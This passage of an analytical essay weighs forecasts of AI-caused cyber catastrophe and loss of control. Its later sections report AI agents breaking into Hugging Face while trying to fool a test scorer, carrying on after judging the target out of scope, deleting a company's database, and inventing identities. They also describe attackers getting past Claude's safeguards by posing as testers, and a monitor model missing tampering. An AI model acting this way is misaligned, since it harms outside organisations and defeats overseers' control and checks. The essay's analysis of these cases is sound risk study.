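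The withdrawal hurt OpenAI, but probably not much. OpenAI immediately offered customers GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it advertised as nearly as good as Astra. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released version 6.2 of both by late November, so the withdrawal delayed the top model by about two months. OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason for it, since a model that breaks into other companies could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI found a serious fault in one product, but we can't infer much from it about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

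Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Anthropic has also confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share offering, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, so some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing. Warning that an industry's products might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage seems a risky way to attract investors, though it could help a company that wants them to see it as the careful one.

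A company gives up less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a slower race. A company's call for rules that bind everyone is weak evidence of its motives, because it would want such rules whether it feared a catastrophe or only wanted to protect its lead. Restrictions that a company accepts before its rivals do, such as admitting outside evaluators, are stronger evidence, but soon after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators as well.

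### Grading the forecasts

The AI Futures Project published a grade for its own predictions in *AI 2027*, which none of the officials in the cyber table did for theirs. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65 percent of the speed *AI 2027* had forecast.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
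| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The grade depends on how one calculates it. The authors averaged over categories because 7 of their 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of the 15 would give 75 percent, and the median would be 84 percent. They had also published a faulty graph of the length of tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace on that graph and 104 percent of the pace their model actually implied. The authors were grading themselves and could have been generous, but they chose the lower overall figure and showed enough of their working for readers to disagree.

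Kokotajlo's group also moved its dates later, and by January 2026 it expected AI to take over programming in the early 2030s and become superintelligent around 2034, tportal reported. Kokotajlo said the group's estimates had been later than 2027 even when the story came out. This looks like the cyber forecasts that Lewis ridiculed, in which the danger was always two or three years away. The difference is that Kokotajlo's group compared its predictions with events, published the shortfall and revised its dates. That difference will count for less if the dates keep moving a year later with each year that passes.

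Other forecasts of rapid AI progress may also overestimate its pace. Chan and colleagues cite "tentative extrapolations" suggesting that AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. These extend METR's measurements, which show the length of task that AI can complete doubling about every three months since 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared such curves with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the length of real tasks AI completed at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable detail.

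Some forecasters have instead underestimated the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast assumed that AI methods would become about 30 percent more efficient each year. A later review, quoted in the comments on LessWrong's copy of the grading, put the actual figure at about 200 percent. Over five years, methods would become about 4 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. Respondents to the survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* erred in both directions. They expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual best was 81 percent, but they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

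CSET found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off, even if AI does more and more of the research.

### A record on capability, not on harm

Nearly all of these grades concern what AI can do or how much money it makes. The most important prediction in *AI 2027*, human extinction, has no grade because its date is 2030, and the authors left it out of their revised forecast. A reader commenting on the grading noted that nobody can score a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes seriously wrong.

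The few checkable predictions about harm have a mixed record. *AI 2027* predicted that chatbots in 2025 would no longer misbehave as badly as they had in 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly prompted it, but its authors accept that the incident may count against the prediction, which would then have been too optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as close to a reasonable history of the next four years, though the post's writer co-authored *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge. The forecast was right about much of what AI would be able to do but greatly overestimated the effect of AI propaganda.

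AI companies have found plenty of evidence that their models misbehave, but little evidence of serious damage. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Amodei himself wrote that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

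Officials who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor were right that intruders could get into power companies and military networks, but wrong to suggest that national paralysis would soon follow. AI forecasters' successes so far have likewise been in predicting what the technology can do. Forecasting how quickly AI learns to program takes knowledge of computing power and algorithms. Forecasting deaths also takes knowledge of what AI systems would do with their abilities and how well people could stop them, and even the best forecasters of AI progress have almost no record on those questions.

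## AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure

Predictions that people will use AI to attack infrastructure are easier to test than predictions of extinction, because they can be compared with three decades of earlier attacks and because spies and criminals are already using AI to break into networks. In 2026 governments, technology companies and investors warned that much worse attacks were close.

### The warnings of 2026

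The most official of these warnings is *The AI shift in cyber risk*, dated June 22, 2026. It was signed jointly by the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They expected the most advanced AI models to surpass the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, referring to what AI models will be able to do. The agencies did not describe an attack, give a probability, or say how to measure whether a model had surpassed expectations.

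The press made the warning more frightening. The headline of Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* contains a prediction the agencies never made. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* attributes to The Guardian the claim that AI models able to take down governments were only months away. The agencies' advice was much less dramatic. They told organizations to take unnecessary systems offline, replace unsupported software, install fixes faster and rehearse for break-ins, and they admitted that these steps "are not new".

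Other warnings were more specific about the harm. The open letter of August 27 named hospitals and water facilities among the targets. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* cites an Axios report that the AI company insiders who expected a catastrophe within a year thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that knocked out financial services, internet access or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company did not treat such scenarios as inevitable. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Dario Amodei's related warning about a swarm of agents "far-fetched".

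Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was certain that an attack on an unprecedented scale would come but unsure when. "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know," he said in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Other former officials thought a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous.

In *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, published by Axios on November 22, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported talking to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, all of whom expected constant and "highly disruptive" cyberattacks over the next 18 months. Their agreement is striking because the group included both enthusiasts and critics of AI, but most of them spoke privately, so readers cannot check what each one predicted. One who spoke openly, Horacio Rozanski, runs Booz Allen, a large government contractor that sells cybersecurity.

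The prediction is also easy to fulfill. The best case described to VandeHei and Allen was losing bank access or air travel for a day now and then. Americans had just had a similar disruption in November, without any attacker. If outages become more common, people will say the 50 leaders were right, even if no one traces the outages to a hacker.

The severe attack the leaders described was milder than Panetta's. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the column, probably only a state could black out a whole region. Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek financial newspaper, reports that the column also said even a successful attack would probably stay regional, because the United States has thousands of utilities and no single switch for the grid. John Arquilla had made much the same objection to Panetta in 2012.

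| Warning | Predicted event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies, June 22 | AI models transform attack and defense | "Months" | None |
| Open letter, August 27 | A wave of attacks on hospitals, water and the internet | Perhaps months | None |
| AI company insiders, October | A catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack | 6 to 12 months | None |
| Bridgewater, November 13 | An economically destabilizing attack | One year | One in three |
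| More than 50 leaders, November 22 | Constant, highly disruptive attacks | 18 months | None |

### Scoring a one-in-three forecast

Of those in the table, only Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, gives a probability. In *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, Attar and Habib (2026) wrote that the firm was managing money on the basis of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year".

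A fund that invests on a forecast can lose money if the forecast is wrong, so it has a better reason than most officials to give an estimate it believes. But it can also profit if other investors come to share its fears after it has invested. Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* ("Investment guru issues grim warning about the AI boom") reports that Greg Jensen, the fund's co-chief investment officer, was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic. That might have given him a motive to play the danger down, but he said publicly that history suggests nobody will act until AI starts killing people.

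Suppose a skeptic puts the chance at 5 percent instead. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the coming year's events should change our confidence in each forecaster.

| Outcome by November 2027 | Bridgewater's probability | Skeptic's probability | How far the odds move |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack | 33% | 5% | 6.7 times towards Bridgewater |
| No attack | 67% | 95% | 1.4 times towards the skeptic |

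Someone who starts out thinking the two forecasts equally credible should give Bridgewater's a probability of about 87 percent after an attack and still about 41 percent after a quiet year. Even if Bridgewater repeated its forecast every November, the odds against it would pass 20 to 1 only after nine quiet years in a row. A quiet 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against Bridgewater's forecast, although commentators will probably claim that it discredits the forecast.

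This scoring works only if both sides agree beforehand on what "economically destabilizing" means. NotPetya cost perhaps $10 billion and did not destabilize the world economy, so the threshold should be higher. They would also have to agree on who must have caused the damage. Attar and Habib treated the Microsoft outage of November 12 as a type of disruption likely to become more common, but admitted they did not know whether anyone malicious was involved. An accident like that one should not count as an attack.

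Thirty-five years without a cyber Pearl Harbor rule out a constant risk above about 8 percent a year, so the forecast of a one-in-three chance makes sense only if AI has raised the risk or the forecast event is smaller than a cyber Pearl Harbor. Henderson and colleagues' model predicts a loss of roughly $200 billion about once every 206 years. If the mix of small and large attacks stayed the same, attacks would have to become about 80 times as frequent to raise the chance of such a loss in a given year to one in three. For a loss a tenth of that size, which the model predicts every 28 years, they would have to become about 11 times as frequent. Both estimates are very uncertain because the model is.

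Attar and Habib argue that the risk has changed. They collected public disclosures, news reports and company filings, adjusted the totals for late reporting, and found that both the number of cyber incidents and the share attributed to AI had "skyrocketed". The rise in incidents is the more useful finding, because the share attributed to AI can also rise when investigators start looking for AI. But most of the incidents counted are data thefts, so the total is weak evidence about whether the largest attacks are becoming more common at the same rate.

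### What AI systems can do in tests

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practicing attacks, provide better evidence that something has changed. Britain's AI Security Institute has one with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of an entire corporate network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. No model had done so before. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

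Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement between the two versions, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The evidence for the longer trend is stronger. In late 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task an AI model could complete was doubling about every eight months, and by early 2026 it had shortened that estimate to under five months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

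To cause a blackout, an attacker who has breached a corporate network must still disrupt the industrial control system, so the institute also built a seven-step range that includes this task. In March 2026 it reported that the best models completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. Two months later it reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. The March result therefore no longer supports the claim that AI cannot handle industrial equipment.

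The ranges are easier to attack than a real power company. No defenders are watching the simulated network and trying to remove the intruder, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. There are also no operators to restore power by hand, as there were in Ukraine. The results show that a model can get from an office computer to a control system and disrupt it, but not how long an outage would last.

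In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, which none of its earlier models had reached. That level is for models that could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgment of what the model could do without restrictions, and OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group. Attackers have so far mostly used cheaper models.

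### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organizations. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people had made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

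Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. The percentages came from Anthropic alone, and other security researchers complained that it had not published the technical traces needed to confirm the story. Still, Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a story about spies misusing its own product.

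A year later, attackers no longer needed to build such a system themselves. On November 13, 2026, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned about a free program that a developer had released in July. Penetration testing means breaking into a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language, and its AI agents do most of the remaining work. The program has no model of its own and can use models from many companies, but the attackers' installations that analysts examined mostly used inexpensive ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

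Criminals and spies had been using ARTEX since at least August against targets that included energy companies and hospitals. In some cases they chose a target and gained control of a privileged account on its network in less than three hours. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a paid version are still circulating. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations visible from the internet.

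The largest known case involved ConnectWise, an American company whose software helps other firms manage their customers' computers. In October a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to China gained control of some ConnectWise cloud applications. The group used the applications' credentials to try to sign in to the Microsoft 365 accounts of ConnectWise's customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

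The number of victims is easy to overstate. In one copy of the FBI's notice, the attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers. In the text that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later, it "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" the same number. The second wording agrees with Microsoft's account. Huntress, a security company, first confirmed unauthorized sign-ins at 162 customers and a day later counted more than 300. Nobody has published a final total, but the 2,250 figure is about seven times the number of break-ins Huntress had confirmed.

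Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 automated password guesses, all of which failed. The attackers got in with stolen ConnectWise credentials instead, and nobody has explained how they obtained those. Automation then let them work through a long list of customers within seconds of each other. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found evidence consistent with Microsoft's claim that an AI agent drove the attack, but described the tools as "steered by an operator". Attar and Habib say most attackers still keep a person involved, though they expect that to change soon.

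iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists three other cases. In the attack on South Korean banks, the security company CrowdStrike says that the hacker used Chinese models to steal the data and Claude Code to look for buyers, Entrepreneur reported.

| Campaign | Known reach | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Spying with Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 targets; a few break-ins | Stolen information |
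| ConnectWise, October 2026 | More than 2,250 customers tried; more than 300 entered | Several cloud services offline for days |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |
| South Korean gang, 2026 | More than 90 organizations | About 8.2 million records stolen; seven arrests |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese spy group, 2026 | More than 200 targets in 14 countries; at least nine break-ins | No damage reported |

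These attacks are espionage, theft and some disruption. None is known to have broken machinery, cut off power or killed anyone. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Storm-0940 mainly aims to steal data and that ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had touched customers' backups. These attackers seem to have wanted information or money, so the absence of destruction is weak evidence that AI-assisted attackers could not cause it.

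The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda are poor examples because both are state-linked spy groups that probably had skilled staff already. The South Korean gang is a better example if its members turn out to have been amateurs.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

To give defenders a head start, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a program that lets selected organizations use their most capable models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities reach freely available models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports this approach and recommends that every organization strengthen its defenses within the next few months, first by fixing the most important flaws and then by using AI to watch for intruders.

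Attar and Habib think the defenders are falling behind anyway. They report that the number of flaws attackers exploit before a fix exists has roughly doubled since the first freely available models with real hacking ability came out in the summer of 2026. Attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of 11 days after it becomes public, down from a month. A published fix reveals where the flaw was, and AI helps attackers exploit it before everyone has installed the fix.

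Defenders also have more to protect. Programmers are using AI to write huge amounts of new software, which could contain more flaws in total even if each line is slightly safer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warned in March that employees were setting up their own AI agents and unknowingly connecting them to work systems, which gives intruders another way in.

Much of the pessimism rests on the old argument that defenders have to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one, which is roughly true of getting into a network. Once an intruder is inside, the defenders can gain the advantage, because causing a blackout takes a long series of steps and a single alert may end the attempt, as it did at the large Polish heating plant. The FBI noted that ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which should help defenders notice it, though they may have less than three hours to react.

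*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and finds that AI strengthens some, weakens others and does not affect the rest. For infrastructure, a lot depends on how quickly owners can fix the flaws AI finds. A software company can fix a flaw and send out the update the same day, but a utility may have to wait until it can safely shut equipment down, and hurried fixes can cause failures themselves. So for some years AI may help attackers more than defenders at old power stations and water plants, even if it favors defenders at large technology companies.

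### Which protections AI removes

The shortage of skilled attackers is the protection AI has weakened most. ARTEX has made the skills for breaking into an office network easy to get. Axios described one person running campaigns that used to take whole teams. More intruders will probably get as far as Sandworm's had by the summer of 2015, when they were inside a utility's office network and looking for a way to the breakers.

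Learning how a particular plant works is harder to automate than attacking common software. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that AI suits hacking because developers can generate useful training data through experiments and by having AI systems play against themselves. An AI system can attack a copy of a common program thousands of times until something works, but it can't practice on a working substation without someone noticing, and few attackers own a replica.

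But this protection is weakening too. The industrial range showed that a model can work out an unfamiliar control system during an attack, at least in a simulation. AI could also help intruders understand stolen manuals and diagrams like those Volt Typhoon took from the utility in Littleton. And an AI programming assistant might catch careless mistakes like the one that spoiled Sandworm's relay tool in 2016.

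AI reduces the work needed for an attack much more than it changes what a government gains from one. A blackout that lasts a few hours doesn't become more useful in a negotiation when it takes less work to cause. For ransomware gangs, less work per attack makes more victims worth attacking, so hospitals and small utilities can expect more disruption. People who want destruction for its own sake would benefit most from needing less skill, because neither low gain nor fear of retaliation would hold them back.

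Fear of retaliation still restrains governments. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, said in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that countries know the United States might respond to a cyberattack with more than a cyberattack. But retaliation requires knowing whom to blame, and AI-written code, like one of the data-wiping programs used in Poland, can give investigators few clues to who is responsible. When spies and criminals in several countries all use ARTEX, its use in an attack no longer identifies the attacker.

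Several experts told Axios that an accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about AI both carrying out attacks and detecting them, then passing its conclusions to human decision-makers. Healey and Jervis feared that a government would mistake a small intrusion for the start of a war, and faster attacks would leave it less time to check.

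Manual recovery is the protection that AI affects least directly. Even if hacking improves, engineers can still close breakers by hand, as long as the equipment works and there are enough engineers. There could be too few if attackers hit many sites at once. A program that could study each network it entered and adapt to what it found would make such attacks easier, because attackers would give up less control to reach many targets.

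In a 2025 paper, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argued that armed forces could build such weapons and that rivalry between states makes them a catastrophic risk. They recommend international agreements, AI for defense, and non-digital backups, which would preserve the option that rescued the Ukrainian companies. Nobody is known to have used a weapon of this kind. ConnectWise's attackers reached hundreds of organizations in a few days, but they did so through one supplier's credentials, and office accounts are much more alike than power stations are.

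## AI agents that act without authorization, and loss of control

In the AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026, people chose the targets. But in July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the software company Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Some people who expect AI to escape human control see the attack as a small version of what they fear. Others see it as a badly supervised test.

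### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without many of its product safeguards because it wanted to know what the models could do.

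*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, gives the fullest independent account. On July 8 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some that were stuck found they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved, which made up only 22 percent of the test.

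Within hours the agents could calculate the correct answer to any task. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. Either way, the attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the agents got their answers.

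The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets, apparently related to hacking tests, and found no sign that they had altered its public models or software.

The attack ended partly by luck. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents' runs stopped, including the main coordinators', and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. It had reported the intrusion to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

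OpenAI noticed nothing for another six days, while its agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A security alert on July 19 led the company to start shutting down the test. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

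Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the software service, OpenAI's security team closed one route into it and rebuilt it, which erased that board. Agents had set up a new one by July 8, so the partial fix lasted only a few days. The managers in charge of the repair did not know how important the messages were and were not deliberately trying to stop the agents.

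Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models to search them. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The inquiry covered only July 7 to 13, so the account of what happened before and after that week comes from OpenAI.

### Other incidents in 2026

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during security tests dating back to April. The news agency Anadolu reported that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed human error involving an outside company that helped run the tests, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

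The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access and set no limits on which systems the model could enter, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The conduct of OpenAI's agents is harder to excuse, because some wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on. But the institute says that Anthropic's model also continued after its reasoning had raised a problem.

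In August, Britain's AI Security Institute said that agents had invented online identities during its tests to gain improper access to real people and companies. It reportedly counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Other press reports put the number of cases in the dozens, so the total may depend on how serious a violation must be to be counted.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The count shows that the July incident was not unique. It doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many times agents did similar work without trouble.

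Agents have also exceeded their authority in ordinary use. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes one that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. Both agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, as OpenAI's were.

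### How loss of control differs from a cyber Pearl Harbor

None of these incidents was a loss of control in the sense that the operators could not stop or correct what was happening. The table compares that more serious risk with a cyber Pearl Harbor.

| Question | Cyber Pearl Harbor | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to cause harm? | A government or a group of people | An AI system, against its operators' intentions |
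| Can threats deter that party? | Often, if the victim can identify a state | Unclear; there may be no country or people to threaten |
| How much work does each target need? | Months for most power companies, much less for office networks | Less human labor, though equipment still differs between sites |
| Do many copies fail alike? | Yes, where victims share software or a supplier | Probably, because copies of a model have the same training |
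| Can people recover? | So far, usually within hours or weeks | They did in 2026; a capable system might prevent it |
| Do smaller events come first? | Yes, for more than 30 years | They have so far, but a system might hide its intentions |

Deterrence probably explains some of the restraint that governments have shown in cyberspace. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that an AI system may lack the "return address" that retaliation requires. But its developer can be identified, and the threat of lawsuits may make the developer more careful. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out the argument about loss of control discussed below.

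AI agents can respond to penalties without giving up on cheating, as the July attack showed. Many agents avoided looking at the calculated answer to their task because they expected the scorer to disqualify them for having seen it. They looked instead for a way to cheat that the scorer would miss, and that search led them into Hugging Face.

The July attack also gives some evidence about whether copies of a model fail in the same way. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. Most ran on one internal research model. When the same model does the work of hundreds of people, a bad tendency in it can appear hundreds of times at once, and the copies can then encourage one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute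 deadline.

However, the large majority of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the message board. Some that found it called the attack unethical and left, and a few took destructive steps to stop other agents from transferring private data. Copies of a model can behave differently because they have different tasks and have read different things.

If monitoring systems share the faults of the models they watch, they could fail at the same time. The investigators searched the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, though in a smaller role, and found that it missed some of the tampering. They attribute this mostly to the complexity of the tampering, and there is no evidence that the model was covering up for other agents. The case still shows how people could come to depend on one AI system to find out what another has done.

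The most important difference is in recovery. Carlsmith contrasts a loss of control with a nuclear accident, in which the contamination is hard to clean up but does not act to prevent the cleanup. A cyberattack is closer to loss of control in this respect. Sandworm tried to stop Ukrainian engineers from restoring power, but the engineers could still reach the breakers. An AI system might be harder to remove if it had made many hidden copies of itself. Carlsmith imagines a case in which people could remove every copy only by shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers.

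The record of smaller events is also harder to interpret. An AI system with long-term goals might behave well until it was likely to succeed, so its good behavior would be weaker evidence of safety than a lack of incidents is for a power grid. But if the incidents of 2026 are evidence for an eventual loss of control, then years without such incidents must be at least slight evidence against it. Counting both misbehavior and good behavior as signs of danger makes it impossible to test the claim that control will be lost.

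### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided the argument that an existential catastrophe will occur by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures, so the term covers permanent loss of power as well as extinction.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, with funding from Carlsmith's employer. The table gives both sets of figures. The second set comes from Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

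| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Counterpart in a cyber Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 80% | Attackers have the necessary skills |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | Utilities save money by connecting equipment to networks |
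| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use | 40% | 58% | Partial: insecure software is cheap and sells |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | The damage only |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | None |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | None |
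| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | |

Insecure software can look attractive and still be dangerous, but somebody has to exploit it. In Carlsmith's argument, the product itself starts to seek power, and no cyberattack has tested that claim. The $1 trillion in damage in the fourth premise is about 100 times the White House's estimate for NotPetya. A cyber Pearl Harbor that did that much damage would still leave people able to rebuild, so it would not meet the fifth premise.

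Carlsmith's multiplication is correct:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The result is very sensitive to small changes in the figures that nobody could justify or refute. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points would make the product 12 percent, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8 percent. Carlsmith's low and high estimates gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he called his figures "unstable". He raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in a May 2022 note, which included no new figures for the premises.

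Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also produce an answer that is too low. People may not fully assume the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one, and they are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. The superforecasters' median estimates multiply to about 0.2 percent, but they gave 1 percent when asked about the whole argument directly. Part of that gap may be statistical, because multiplying a group's median estimates for each premise does not generally give the group's median answer for the whole argument.

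Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected that it may be more natural to ask what has to go right to avoid catastrophe. If six independent things had to go right and each was 90 percent likely, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent. So the way someone divides up the question can matter more than any figure in it. Carlsmith replied to this kind of objection that a single overall guess can hide how many things must happen for a catastrophe to occur. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 percent, but conceded that by then he was used to his original numbers.

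Dividing up the argument is more useful for showing where people disagree. Carlsmith's figures imply a probability of about 14 percent that the first four premises all hold, and the superforecasters' figures imply 10 percent. Adding the fifth premise lowers these to 5.4 percent and 0.5 percent. Carlsmith and the superforecasters roughly agree about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by AI systems seeking power, but disagree about whether people could stop it from becoming permanent.

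The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, as Carlsmith says, because it depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be, and forecasting skill does not obviously help with that. It is also unclear how hard superforecasters have thought about the subject. One who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament commented on Carlsmith's post that their group had barely argued. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to about AI mostly share his concern.

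Five years later, one could treat the first two premises as true, because companies are spending heavily on agents that can plan and can hack better than most professionals. That would raise the combined probability to about 10 percent with Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, but to only 0.3 percent with the superforecasters' figures. Rapid progress in AI therefore does not by itself settle the disagreement.

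### Whether the incidents support the argument

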